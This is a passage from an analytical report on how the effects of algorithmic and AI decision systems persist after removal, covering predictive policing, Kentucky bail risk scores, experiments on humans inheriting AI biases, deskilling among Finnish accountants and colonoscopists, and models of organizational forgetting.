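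Such a study would still have to establish what the programs did while they were running. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) could not determine whether officers spent their free time in PredPol's boxes, as the company recommended. The few departments that answered either couldn't recall or reported that it had led to no arrests. The inspector general's figures for LASER show 138,498 hours of police time in its zones in 2018, but about half of that came from parked, unmanned police cars, and three zones included police buildings. Excluding the parked cars, each zone received about 4.6 hours of police time a day, and officers spent much of that responding to calls. They spent about half an hour per zone per day on activity they started themselves, such as stops and extra patrols.

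The company behind PredPol remained in business after losing Los Angeles as a customer, and renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

### Kentucky judges and the risk score

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, but the score lost much of its influence while the requirement was still in force. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges significantly changed how they set bail after the law took effect, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Both changes then eroded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

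Feldman and Pentland's distinction between a routine in principle and its performances fits this well. The routine defined by law and the paperwork stayed the same, but the performances changed. Judges could set money bail for a low-risk defendant if they thought it right, and over time they did so more often.

The inspector general's staff found something similar in LASER when they visited eight Areas that had used it for more than two years. Five of the Areas chose Chronic Offenders based on informal suggestions from officers, and three of those five calculated the points anyway so they could enter the names in the database. Anyone who looked only at the database would have concluded that these people were chosen by the point system.

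This kind of drift makes persistence harder to measure. Suppose the benefits office's program lowered the approval rate by 20 percentage points in its first year, but by only 2 in its last because caseworkers had learned to ignore it. If the remaining 2 points disappear when the program is removed, the persistence share is 0 and the removal looks like a complete success, even though 18 of the 20 points had disappeared before then. An organization would need figures from the whole period of use to see this.

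### Why some of the effects lasted

Three cases that differ in so many ways can't establish what causes persistence, but they do count against some simple explanations.

Whether a rule lasts seems to depend more on whether somebody else's work requires the system's output than on whether the rule is written down. Kentucky's rule had the force of state law, but its effect faded, and judges can set bail without relying on a score. LASER's offender program had very little formal documentation, with no special orders or manual, yet the mapping and the meetings around it carried on. An operations center that holds a daily call about where to send officers needs a list of places, and analysts will have to produce one with or without PredPol.

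Discretion let Kentucky's judges abandon the score while it was still in use, but it would also let caseworkers keep a cutoff after their program is gone. Much depends on what people did before the system arrived. The judges had their own way of setting bail and went back to it. Los Angeles commanders already had crime statistics and accountability meetings, so returning to their earlier habits would look much like continuing LASER. In the A-level case, discretion played no part in what survived, because the boards reused the estimates they had on file.

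The cases don't divide neatly by length of use either. LASER and PredPol ran for eight or nine years, which gave the department time to build procedures around them. In Kentucky, the system's influence declined the longer it was in use. The A-level algorithm produced one set of results and was dropped less than a week after the boards published them, but the teachers had finished preparing their grades for it almost two months earlier.

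## Staff judgment that keeps the system's errors

Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits, but staff can also learn to judge as a system does. The caseworkers in the invented benefits office learned the fraud score's two cutoffs, and if those cutoffs are wrong, the caseworkers now make the same mistakes on their own. An *inherited bias* is a systematic error that people learn from an AI system and repeat when working without it.

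### How advice can teach a rule

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. A caseworker with automation bias refuses an application because the screen shows a high score. This bias requires the system to be present, because without a score the caseworker has nothing to defer to.

Staff can also inherit the system's bias in the same situation. A caseworker who handles 40 scored files a day sees 40 examples of an applicant's circumstances paired with a score. After enough of them, the caseworker sees a gap in employment and expects a high score before looking at the number. That expectation continues to influence the caseworker's judgment after the scores are removed.

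People can learn an error this way only if it has a pattern. They can pick up a rule from a program that wrongly gives a high score to everyone with a gap of more than six months, but not from one that wrongly gives a high score to one file in 20 at random.

While the system is running, automation bias and inherited bias look the same, because the caseworker agrees with a wrong score in both. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to remove the advice, give caseworkers the kinds of cases the system got wrong, and compare their answers with those of people who never had the advice. The direction of the errors also matters, because inherited bias, unlike loss of practice, should reproduce the system's own mistakes on these cases.

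### The simulated diagnosis experiments

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments of this kind. Participants imagined that they were diagnosing a fictitious disease from tissue samples. Each sample was a square of 2,500 cells, of which between 20% and 80% were dark and the rest light. Half of the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative. The other half learned the opposite rule. Everyone had to pass a practice round first.

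Some participants then saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each sample, supposedly from an AI. The labels were correct for five of the six kinds of sample and always wrong for samples with 40% dark cells. In the first experiment, the first ten samples included none of these, which gave participants time to start trusting the labels.

That experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only automation bias, because the labels stayed on the screen throughout. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten problem samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it.

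The second experiment added a phase without the AI. Of 199 people recruited online, 100 classified 60 samples with the AI's labels and 99 without them, and then both groups classified 25 more without labels. In the first phase, the assisted group got 35% of the problem samples wrong, compared with 6% in the unassisted group. In the second phase, the error rates were 18% and 5%. On every other kind of sample that had a right answer, the formerly assisted group made errors at most 2% of the time, so they had not become careless in general.

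A persistence share can be calculated from Vicente and Matute's figures, though they do not calculate one themselves. If the unassisted group's error rate in each phase is taken as the "never" figure, the share is (18 − 5) / (35 − 6), or about 0.45.

In the third experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, in either order. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the problem samples wrong while they had it and 33% wrong afterward, a drop too small to be statistically significant. The persistence share is about 0.87, but the baseline is less secure here because no group worked without the AI throughout. The "never" figure of 7% comes instead from the first phase of the group that started without the AI.

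Working alone first did not protect people against the bad advice, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. The error rate of the group that started alone rose from 7% to 37% when the labels appeared. Forty samples provide far less experience than a career, but the result does not support the idea that staff who knew the job before the system arrived are safe from its errors.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for why the errors continued. Participants may have needed time to start looking carefully again after relying on the labels, or they may have learned a new criterion from them. If participants had only needed time, their errors should have declined as the unassisted phase went on, but in the third experiment they did not.

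The unassisted phases also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, the formerly assisted group classified 2.9 of the five on average in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.2 in the unassisted group. In the third, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7. Slow readjustment does not easily explain these differences, because the AI had never given advice on samples of this kind.

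In the second experiment, 58% of the assisted group reported noticing errors by the AI, as did 81% of all participants in the third. Evidently, people can know that a system is sometimes wrong without knowing which of their own judgments to distrust.

Error rates also varied widely between people. In the unassisted phase of the second experiment, the formerly assisted group's average error rate was 18% with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, so a minority of people must have made most of the errors. In an office, a few caseworkers might account for most of the system's remaining influence, and checking a few randomly chosen staff could miss them.

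### Whether warnings reduce the transfer

If people inherit errors because they trust the advice too much, a warning might help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested a warning with the same task. The table gives error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

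| 2026 experiment | Group | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase, without the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (175 students) | No information about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | Told that 80% of the advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Told that 20% of the advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second (198 people online) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
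| Third (243 people online) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned ones in every comparison, but in the first and third experiments the difference after the AI was removed was not statistically significant.

For the third experiment, Vicente and Matute compare each group with people who never had the AI. Unwarned participants made significantly more errors than this group, and warned participants did not. This doesn't show that the warning worked, because the warned group's 15% is about halfway between the 6% of people who never had the AI and the 24% of unwarned participants, and the data can't clearly separate it from either. The second experiment is better evidence. Its warned group made significantly fewer errors than its unwarned group over the whole task,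 and the gap showed no sign of closing after the AI was turned off.

A warning could reduce inherited bias by making people follow bad advice less often. The first two experiments fit this explanation, since the warned groups made fewer errors from the start. In the third, warned participants followed the AI almost as often as the others but kept less of its error afterward. The share that persisted was about 0.32 with the warning and 0.58 without it. These differences are too uncertain to conclude that warnings work in two separate ways.

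Warnings had no clear effect on how people classified the evenly divided samples. In the first two experiments, warned and unwarned people classified them in the AI's direction about equally often.

Participants received all of these warnings before they saw any advice. But when an organization removes a system because it has just discovered a bias, its staff may have been learning from the system for years. The experiments also never told participants which samples the AI got wrong. A specific correction at the time of removal, such as "the program was wrong about employment gaps", might work better than a general warning at the start, but Vicente and Matute did not test one.

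### Evidence from other tasks

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found a similar effect with a real AI product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed White men. Participants chose, from six faces of different races and genders, the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% of the time afterward. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

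Glickman and Sharot's other main experiments never removed the AI, so they cannot measure persistence, but they do help explain the learning. In one task, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that leaned toward "sad". The share of "sad" among their first answers rose from 49.9% before they interacted with the AI to 61.4% in the last block of trials. They could not have been copying the AI, because they gave these answers before seeing its choice.

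In another task, participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that always erred in the same direction biased people's own estimates, but one with equally large random errors did not significantly bias them. This supports the idea that people learn patterns in an algorithm's errors, not just any mistake it makes. A perfectly accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate.

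Participants in the dots experiment believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. Asking staff whether an old system still affects their decisions is therefore a poor way to find out.

Glickman and Sharot leave open how long such effects last, as do Vicente and Matute, whose experiments had the unassisted phase follow the assisted one in the same short session. The online versions from 2026 took about 13 or 14 minutes in total. Almost all the evidence comes from students and online volunteers with no professional stake in the answer.

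The artificial tasks could overstate or understate how much staff keep a system's errors. Professionals can check a system's advice against their own knowledge, and a wrong diagnosis matters to them. But participants in the tissue experiments knew the exact rule for a correct answer and could see the cells. A caseworker deciding whether an application is fraudulent has no such rule, and may have used the system's score for years rather than a few minutes.

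The closest thing to field evidence that Vicente and Matute cite is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, which reported that a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. This resembles what happened in the benefits office, but it is one case, and the explanation is the researchers' interpretation.

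### From one employee to the next

Any errors that staff pick up from an AI system will disappear when those staff leave, unless they have passed the errors on to newcomers who never saw the system.

A fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move, and psychologists have used this illusion to study how arbitrary norms pass to newcomers. Nobody can check how far the light "moved", so people rely on one another's estimates. The encyclopedia article *Autokinetic Effect* describes how Muzafer Sherif used this ambiguity to create a social norm in the laboratory.

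Jacobs and Campbell (1961) planted confederates in small groups to report greatly exaggerated movement. They replaced the confederates one at a time with ordinary participants, then replaced the earliest participants with new ones. The exaggeration outlasted the last confederate by about four or five generations, but it shrank until people reported roughly what they would have without any influence. An arbitrary norm can therefore survive a complete change of members, though in this experiment it did not survive indefinitely.

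How much of the exaggeration survives depends heavily on how much is kept at each handover. If every generation keeps 60% of the exaggeration it learned from the one before, 8% is left after five generations, compared with 59% if every generation keeps 90%.

Zucker (1977) used the same illusion to test whether the social setting affects how faithfully people pass on a norm. She told some participants only that they were doing a task with another person, and told others that they were working in an organization. In a third version, the person giving the estimates also held a job title. Participants passed the norm on more faithfully when they thought they were in an organization, and most faithfully when it came from someone with a title. In a later review, Zucker (1987) defined an institutional practice as one that is rule-like and not tied to particular people. A newcomer who hears "we refuse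 anyone with more than two addresses" may take it for the office's way of working and never learn that it started as a colleague's guess about a program.

Fraud decisions are less ambiguous than an illusion, however, because some are eventually shown to be right or wrong. Two more recent experiments used tasks with a measurable score and put an algorithm at the start of the chain.

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) had 177 people plan routes through small networks in which each move won or lost points. Participants played in chains of eight, and each watched the previous player's route before choosing one. In half of the chains, an algorithm took the second position. People tend to avoid routes that start with a large loss, even when a bigger gain follows, and the researchers gave the algorithm the opposite tendency.

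On networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, players who came directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than they otherwise would have. The next players gained about 13 points, which was not statistically significant, and the gain disappeared after that. When solutions had equal scores, people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from other people. Players did not know who or what had produced a solution, so distrust of machines can't explain the difference. The algorithm's solutions went against the human habit of avoiding losses, and players also copied fewer moves from human solutions that involved large losses.

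A later experiment had a different result. For *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues divided 1,155 people into 30 populations of five generations each. The best strategy was again to accept early losses, this time for much larger gains later. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight players in the initial generation were machines that had learned this strategy.

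The strategy lasted to the final generation in nine of these 15 populations and faded in the other six. In the populations without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered it. The benefit of having had machines declined on average. Populations that had included them outscored the human-only populations by about 405 points in the first generation after the machines and by about 229 in the last.

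Several design differences could explain why the strategy survived better in the later experiment. Players in 2022 saw one predecessor's route through one network. In the later experiment, they saw the average scores of five possible teachers and chose one, and 87% picked the highest scorer. They then practiced on four networks with that teacher's solutions as a guide, which gave them a chance to learn the general strategy. About 30% to 50% of players in each later generation could explain in writing that they should accept losses.

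Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's strategy can last among people if they would rarely find it themselves, can learn it easily, and can see that it works better. In their computer simulations, strategies died out when they were hard to pass on, and more so when noisy rewards made successful people difficult to recognize.

### What would keep an inherited bias going at work

Both chain experiments tracked useful strategies, whereas an inherited bias is an error. If employees could see each other's results as clearly as the players could, they would presumably copy the colleagues who make fewer mistakes, and the bias would become less common. Whether the bias lasts therefore depends largely on whether the office finds out about its errors.

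In the benefits office, feedback mostly would not correct the caseworkers' errors. An investigation may later expose a fraudulent application they approved, but they usually hear nothing after refusing an honest applicant. Suppose they refuse 100 people a month because of the old cutoffs, ten appeal, and six win. The caseworkers see six reversals in 100 refusals and think the cutoffs work well. But if the ten who appealed are typical of everyone refused, 60 of the refusals were wrong. Pressure to work quickly would make this worse, because a caseworker who applies two simple cutoffs closes more files and may look like the best person to learn from.

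Some errors should also last longer than others, since the 2022 chain experiment suggests that people are quicker to drop rules that go against their existing habits. Caseworkers who were already suspicious of people with gaps in their employment could easily keep that cutoff, while a rule they found odd might disappear within a few months.

Staff turnover is slower than the laboratory results may suggest. If a fifth of the caseworkers leave each year, 51% of those who worked with the program are still there after three years. The norm in Jacobs and Campbell's experiment faded over several generations, which took a few rounds of estimates in the laboratory but could take decades in an office. Employees also have far more time than laboratory participants to notice that a rule is wrong, if they get any information about it.

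Zucker's findings suggest that a cutoff will last longer if a supervisor teaches it as office practice. A supervisor could also end it by telling staff to stop using it, but would first have to know that it exists.

The most important missing evidence is about professionals in the months after a system is removed. A good study would test them on the kinds of cases the system was known to get wrong and compare them with similar staff who never used it. It would also test people hired after the removal, to see whether they had learned its errors from colleagues.

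None of these laboratory experiments tested whether people pass on an error they learned from an AI. Vicente and Matute taught people an error with an AI but did not have them teach anyone else. Jacobs and Campbell followed an error from one generation to the next, but it came from human confederates. Brinkmann and colleagues started their chains with machines, but followed useful strategies rather than errors. Researchers could test this cheaply by having participants in Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments train newcomers, with and without feedback on their mistakes.

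## Skills lost while the system was running

*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through disuse while a machine does the task. On its own, it does not keep a system's behavior in place. Caseworkers who have learned a program's errors can repeat them without the program, but forgetting how to assess an application does not by itself make caseworkers repeat those errors.

Staff who have lost a skill make mistakes of every kind. They can repeat the program's own errors when they turn for help to something connected with it, such as its old decisions, its forms, or a similar product from another supplier.

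### The Finnish accountants

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the most detailed case, a Finnish IT services company of almost 1,000 people, called AccComp in the paper. Its accountants kept records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Companies spread the cost of these assets over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland, a company's accounts and its tax return can show different amounts of depreciation. If a client writes off 100 on a machine in its accounts but claims only 60 for tax, the accountant has to record the other 40. After a few years without such entries, the two sets of figures disagree and the cause is hard to trace.

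A specialized program did nearly all of this work. The accountants entered the details of each asset, and the program calculated the depreciation and filled in forms identical to the tax office's own. It also prepared answers to questions tax officials were likely to ask. The accountants trusted it completely, and neither auditors nor the tax office complained about its reports.

In 2015, AccComp replaced this program and its general accounting system with one package that did not automate fixed assets. The accountants had asked for certain features but could not name everything they needed, because they did not know everything the old program did. The project left out the function that allocated depreciation differences to the assets as a "luxury feature", and nobody did the allocation by hand because nobody knew it was necessary. The accountants found out when the balance sheets stopped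 matching, and by then two years of allocations were missing.

AccComp's staff recovered the lost skills by studying the law, taking courses at the chamber of commerce and writing manuals for each other. They also copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and used it to work out the program's rules. The old program still displayed past client data, so they could compare its figures with their new calculations. For the hardest cases, AccComp paid for advice from the company that had sold it the program.

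Much of this help came from the removed system or its supplier. That did no harm at AccComp, where the program had apparently been right. If the program had contained an error, a spreadsheet based on its form could have reproduced the error, and checking the spreadsheet against the program's old figures would have seemed to confirm the wrong result. The case shows how a removed system can shape the manual work that follows, but it includes no example of a fault surviving the removal.

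The evidence for deskilling is thin. Only three of the people the researchers interviewed had used both systems, and one of them had never handled fixed assets before the old program arrived, so she had no manual skill to lose. Nobody tested the accountants before or after the removal, so the finding that they forgot things rests on their own recollections. Poor planning of the replacement could also explain part of the trouble, since AccComp's managers chose the new package without knowing what the old one did.

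### How reliance wears skills down

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues returned to AccComp in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). They increased the number of interviews from 18 to 25 and counted four employees who had experienced the loss of skill firsthand. The two papers describe the same case, so the second does not independently confirm the first. They also differ on how long the company used the program. The 2018 paper gives over a decade, while the 2023 paper dates the program's introduction to 2008, seven years before its removal.

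The later paper explains the loss with four feedback loops, which are chains of causes that lead back to their starting point. Two *balancing* loops reduce the burden of the task, and two *reinforcing* loops increase dependence on the program.

| Loop | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| Mindfulness (balancing) | The task is a burden, so accountants work through it attentively. They slowly get better at it, and it becomes less of a burden. |
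| Reliance (balancing) | The task is a burden, so accountants leave it to the program, and the burden falls at once. |
| Individual skill erosion (reinforcing) | Reliance makes accountants complacent. They pay less attention and lose skill, the task becomes harder to do by hand, and they rely on the program more. |
| Organizational skill erosion (reinforcing) | Reliance improves the company's results, so managers see no need to enforce training. Accountants pay less attention, lose skill and rely on the program more. |

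The two balancing loops compete because an accountant who hands a task to the program gets no practice at it. Relying on the program works immediately, but skill takes time to build.

The accountants at AccComp stopped paying attention and rarely opened the feature that explained the program's calculations. One recalled tuning out during training on new tax rules because the supplier would build them into the program. Another copied the program's suggested answers to the tax office without thinking much about them, although the accountants were legally responsible for the reports.

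To guard against this, AccComp made one accountant responsible for following changes in the rules and teaching them to the others. But it only encouraged the others to attend outside training and never checked what they knew. The accountant in charge disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterward, taking much of the remaining expertise.

The program's reliability helped hide the accountants' loss of skill. If it had made errors, they would have had to investigate and would have stayed in practice. The explanation feature may have made the loss worse, because the accountants felt they could look up the reasoning whenever they needed it.

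After the removal, the accountants pleaded for the automation to come back. Their managers refused at first, saying accountants should have this knowledge themselves. By mid-2017, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and AccComp then tried to add some automation to the new package. Deskilled staff thus create demand for a similar system, even where management has decided against one.

The loops plausibly explain what happened, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used the same interviews to derive the loops and to illustrate them. They also showed the model to practicing accountants, who found it understandable and relevant. Their response helps show whether the model is useful, but it cannot establish that complacency caused the loss of skill.

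### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Medicine has better numbers because clinics already record how often doctors find what they are looking for. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to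 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

The clinics were still using the AI, however. The software was on or off depending on the date, so a doctor might work with it one day and without it the next. The study therefore measured unaided work during a period of use, not after a clinic had removed the software.

The drop also has other possible causes. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience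 could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

Some of the study's figures support this caution. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Busier clinics would tend to lower detection rates both with and without the AI, but so would doctors who had begun to search less carefully in both cases. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

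van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, propose that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. The study has no data on how the doctors divided their attention, so this remains a guess. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for better-controlled trials.

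A Norwegian trial comes much closer to the situation after an AI system is removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

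| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the inexperienced group's odds of finding a polyp were only 3% higher than before the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the raw figures, this group appears to have kept more than half of its improvement, mostly because three of its seven doctors, all with below-average detection rates at the start, performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

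The trial does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is close in size to the Polish drop. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The trial did not count polyps under 5 millimeters, so it would have missed a decline that affected only those.

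Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. This would reconcile the two studies, but nobody has followed the same doctors through a measured drop and a later recovery.

A third study tracked 53 doctors for three years, with and without AI. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who were good at finding adenomas at the start kept improving in unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, described this as robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors, but acknowledged that the study covered a single center and that the research team included developers of the AI system. Three more years of experience could explain the improvement as well as the AI could. The editorial is wrong that the Polish decline was greatest among less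 experienced doctors, since all the doctors in that study were experienced.

Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for colonoscopy, where there is one warning from a period when the AI was still in use and one trial that found no significant loss after its removal.

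### People who never learned the task

The Finnish accountant who had never handled fixed assets by hand is an example of *never-skilling*, in which newcomers never learn a skill because a machine was already doing the task when they arrived. Never-skilling can do more damage than deskilling after a system is removed, because relearning a forgotten task is often faster than learning it for the first time.

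In a large organization, the share of such people grows every year. At the benefits office's turnover rate of a fifth a year, the share would reach 79% after seven years, which is how long AccComp's experience lasted according to the later account.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports what happened when students lost access to an AI tool. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints designed by teachers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while students who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as those who had practiced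 without it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without one, and the AI group did not finish the task significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who just had it write the code, but participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

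Both experiments randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, which makes them stronger evidence of cause and effect than the accounting case or the Polish study. But they covered short periods of learning, so they don't show whether a programmer who uses AI for three years becomes permanently less able or catches up after a few weeks without it.

By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better in their later independent work than doctors with conventional training. The comparison involved only six doctors, so one or two talented individuals could account for the result.

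The tools also differ in how much of the work they do. Colonoscopy software marks a suspicious spot, and the doctor still looks at it and decides what it is, while a chatbot can give a student the finished answer. The students' results with the tutoring version suggest that this difference matters a great deal, and that new caseworkers given a fraud score with no explanation would learn very little about how to assess an application, though they might learn the score's cutoffs.

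### What pilots forget

Engineers recognized these problems long before machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate a process partly because they consider the human operator unreliable, then expect the same operator to take over when the automation fails. The operator gets little practice while the automation is working and usually takes over when something unusual has happened, so the job demands more skill than before.

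She also foresaw never-skilling. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, and the plants benefited from knowledge that the next generation of supervisors would not have. Another of her ironies, which fits AccComp closely, is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because people so rarely have to step in.

Pilots' skills fade at different rates. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing a failed instrument.

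If office work is similar, staff will remember the visible steps of a task longer than they keep the judgment it requires. A caseworker may still know how to fill in every field of an application but have forgotten what makes an employment history suspicious. A manager who watched this caseworker for an afternoon might wrongly conclude that staff could still work the old way.

In response to this loss of skill, American regulators require airline pilots to train in manually controlled departures, arrivals and slow flight, among other maneuvers. Since 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration has also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in normal operations when conditions are suitable. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals similarly schedule periods of work or simulation without AI and keep separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

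Practice alone may not preserve skills, though. After their clinics introduced AI, the Polish doctors still performed 47% of their examinations without it, far more practice than any hospital is likely to schedule. If the AI caused their decline, regular work without it did not prevent that decline.

### How fast an organization forgets

Economists describe the loss of know-how in an organization with a simple equation:

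K(t) = λK(t−1) + new experience

An organization loses some of its experience each month as people forget what they learned and departing employees take their knowledge with them. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) estimated that Lockheed retained about 96% of its experience from one month to the next while producing the L-1011 airliner.

If an AI system takes over a task completely, nobody gains new manual experience, and the stock shrinks by 4% a month:

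| Time without manual work | Calculation | Experience left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.96¹² | 61% |
| 2 years | 0.96²⁴ | 38% |
| 3 years | 0.96³⁶ | 23% |
| 7 years | 0.96⁸⁴ | 3% |

These percentages measure experience, which falls faster than performance. If each doubling of experience reduces the work needed per file by 20%, a common assumption for manufacturing, an office with 38% of its former experience needs about 37% more work per file than before.

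In the model, partial practice slows the decline but does not prevent it. Suppose the benefits office had a stable stock of 100, losing 4 percent each month and gaining 4 from new cases. If it keeps a quarter of its cases manual, it gains only 1 a month. After two years it has 53 left, compared with 38 if it had stopped manual work entirely, and in the long run the stock settles at 25.

The office rebuilds skill as slowly as it loses it. If it removes the program after two years without manual work and returns to its old caseload, its stock of skill rises from 38 to 62 in the first year and to 77 by the end of the second. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for staff who once knew the job, since relearning is usually faster than learning, but it is too optimistic for an office of newcomers if the experienced people who would have taught them have left.

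The result depends heavily on λ. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated a monthly λ of around 0.75 for the building of Liberty ships during the Second World War, which would leave only 3% after a year. Later work on the same ships found much slower forgetting. No one has estimated λ for an office that handed its decisions to an AI system, so 0.96 is an illustration and should not be used as a forecast.

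The Polish clinics performed 648 unaided examinations in the second period, 18% fewer than in the first. Under the equation, with a λ of 0.96, that reduction would lower the doctors' experience by about 2% over three months, far too little to explain a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the AI was responsible, it more likely changed how carefully the doctors looked than what they were able to see, which agrees with Osmani's suggestion about habits. Habits might also recover faster than skills after the AI is removed.

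However, a single stock is a crude measure of what an organization knows, because an office could retain most of its experience and still fail if nobody remembered one step. AccComp's worst problem came from one missing fact, that someone had to allocate the depreciation differences.

### Skills worth giving up

People have always dropped skills that tools made unnecessary. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention cursive writing and manual gear changes, and accept that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time from learning more useful ones. They object to losing a skill when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand. By this standard, AccComp's accountants needed their skills, because they answered to clients and the tax office for figures they could not explain.

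The company's accounting manager valued the know-how his team had regained and saw the change as a return to its roots. But he also said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the only way forward. If every competitor automates the task, a company that keeps doing it manually may go out of business.

How much skill to keep depends partly on how likely the organization is to need it. In the earlier example of the rising cost of leaving, a return to manual work after five years cost 400. Suppose that regular practice costs 15 a year, or 75 over five years, and would cut the cost of a return by 250, to 150. Practice then pays for itself if the chance of a return is above 30%. Few managers would put the chance that high for a system that works well.

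This calculation leaves out two benefits of practice. Staff who can still do the task are better at noticing the system's errors, so their skill is useful even if the office never removes the system. If the office removes the system because it treated applicants unfairly, applicants benefit from staff who can decide cases without consulting the old outputs. The office has little financial reason to count either benefit if applicants bear most of the harm.

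An organization needs only some of its employees to keep the skill. A benefits office could have a small group decide a random sample of applications before seeing the score, and rotate caseworkers through the group. Making the group too small is risky, as AccComp found when the one person it relied on resigned. New employees should take part too, because this may be their only chance to learn the job.

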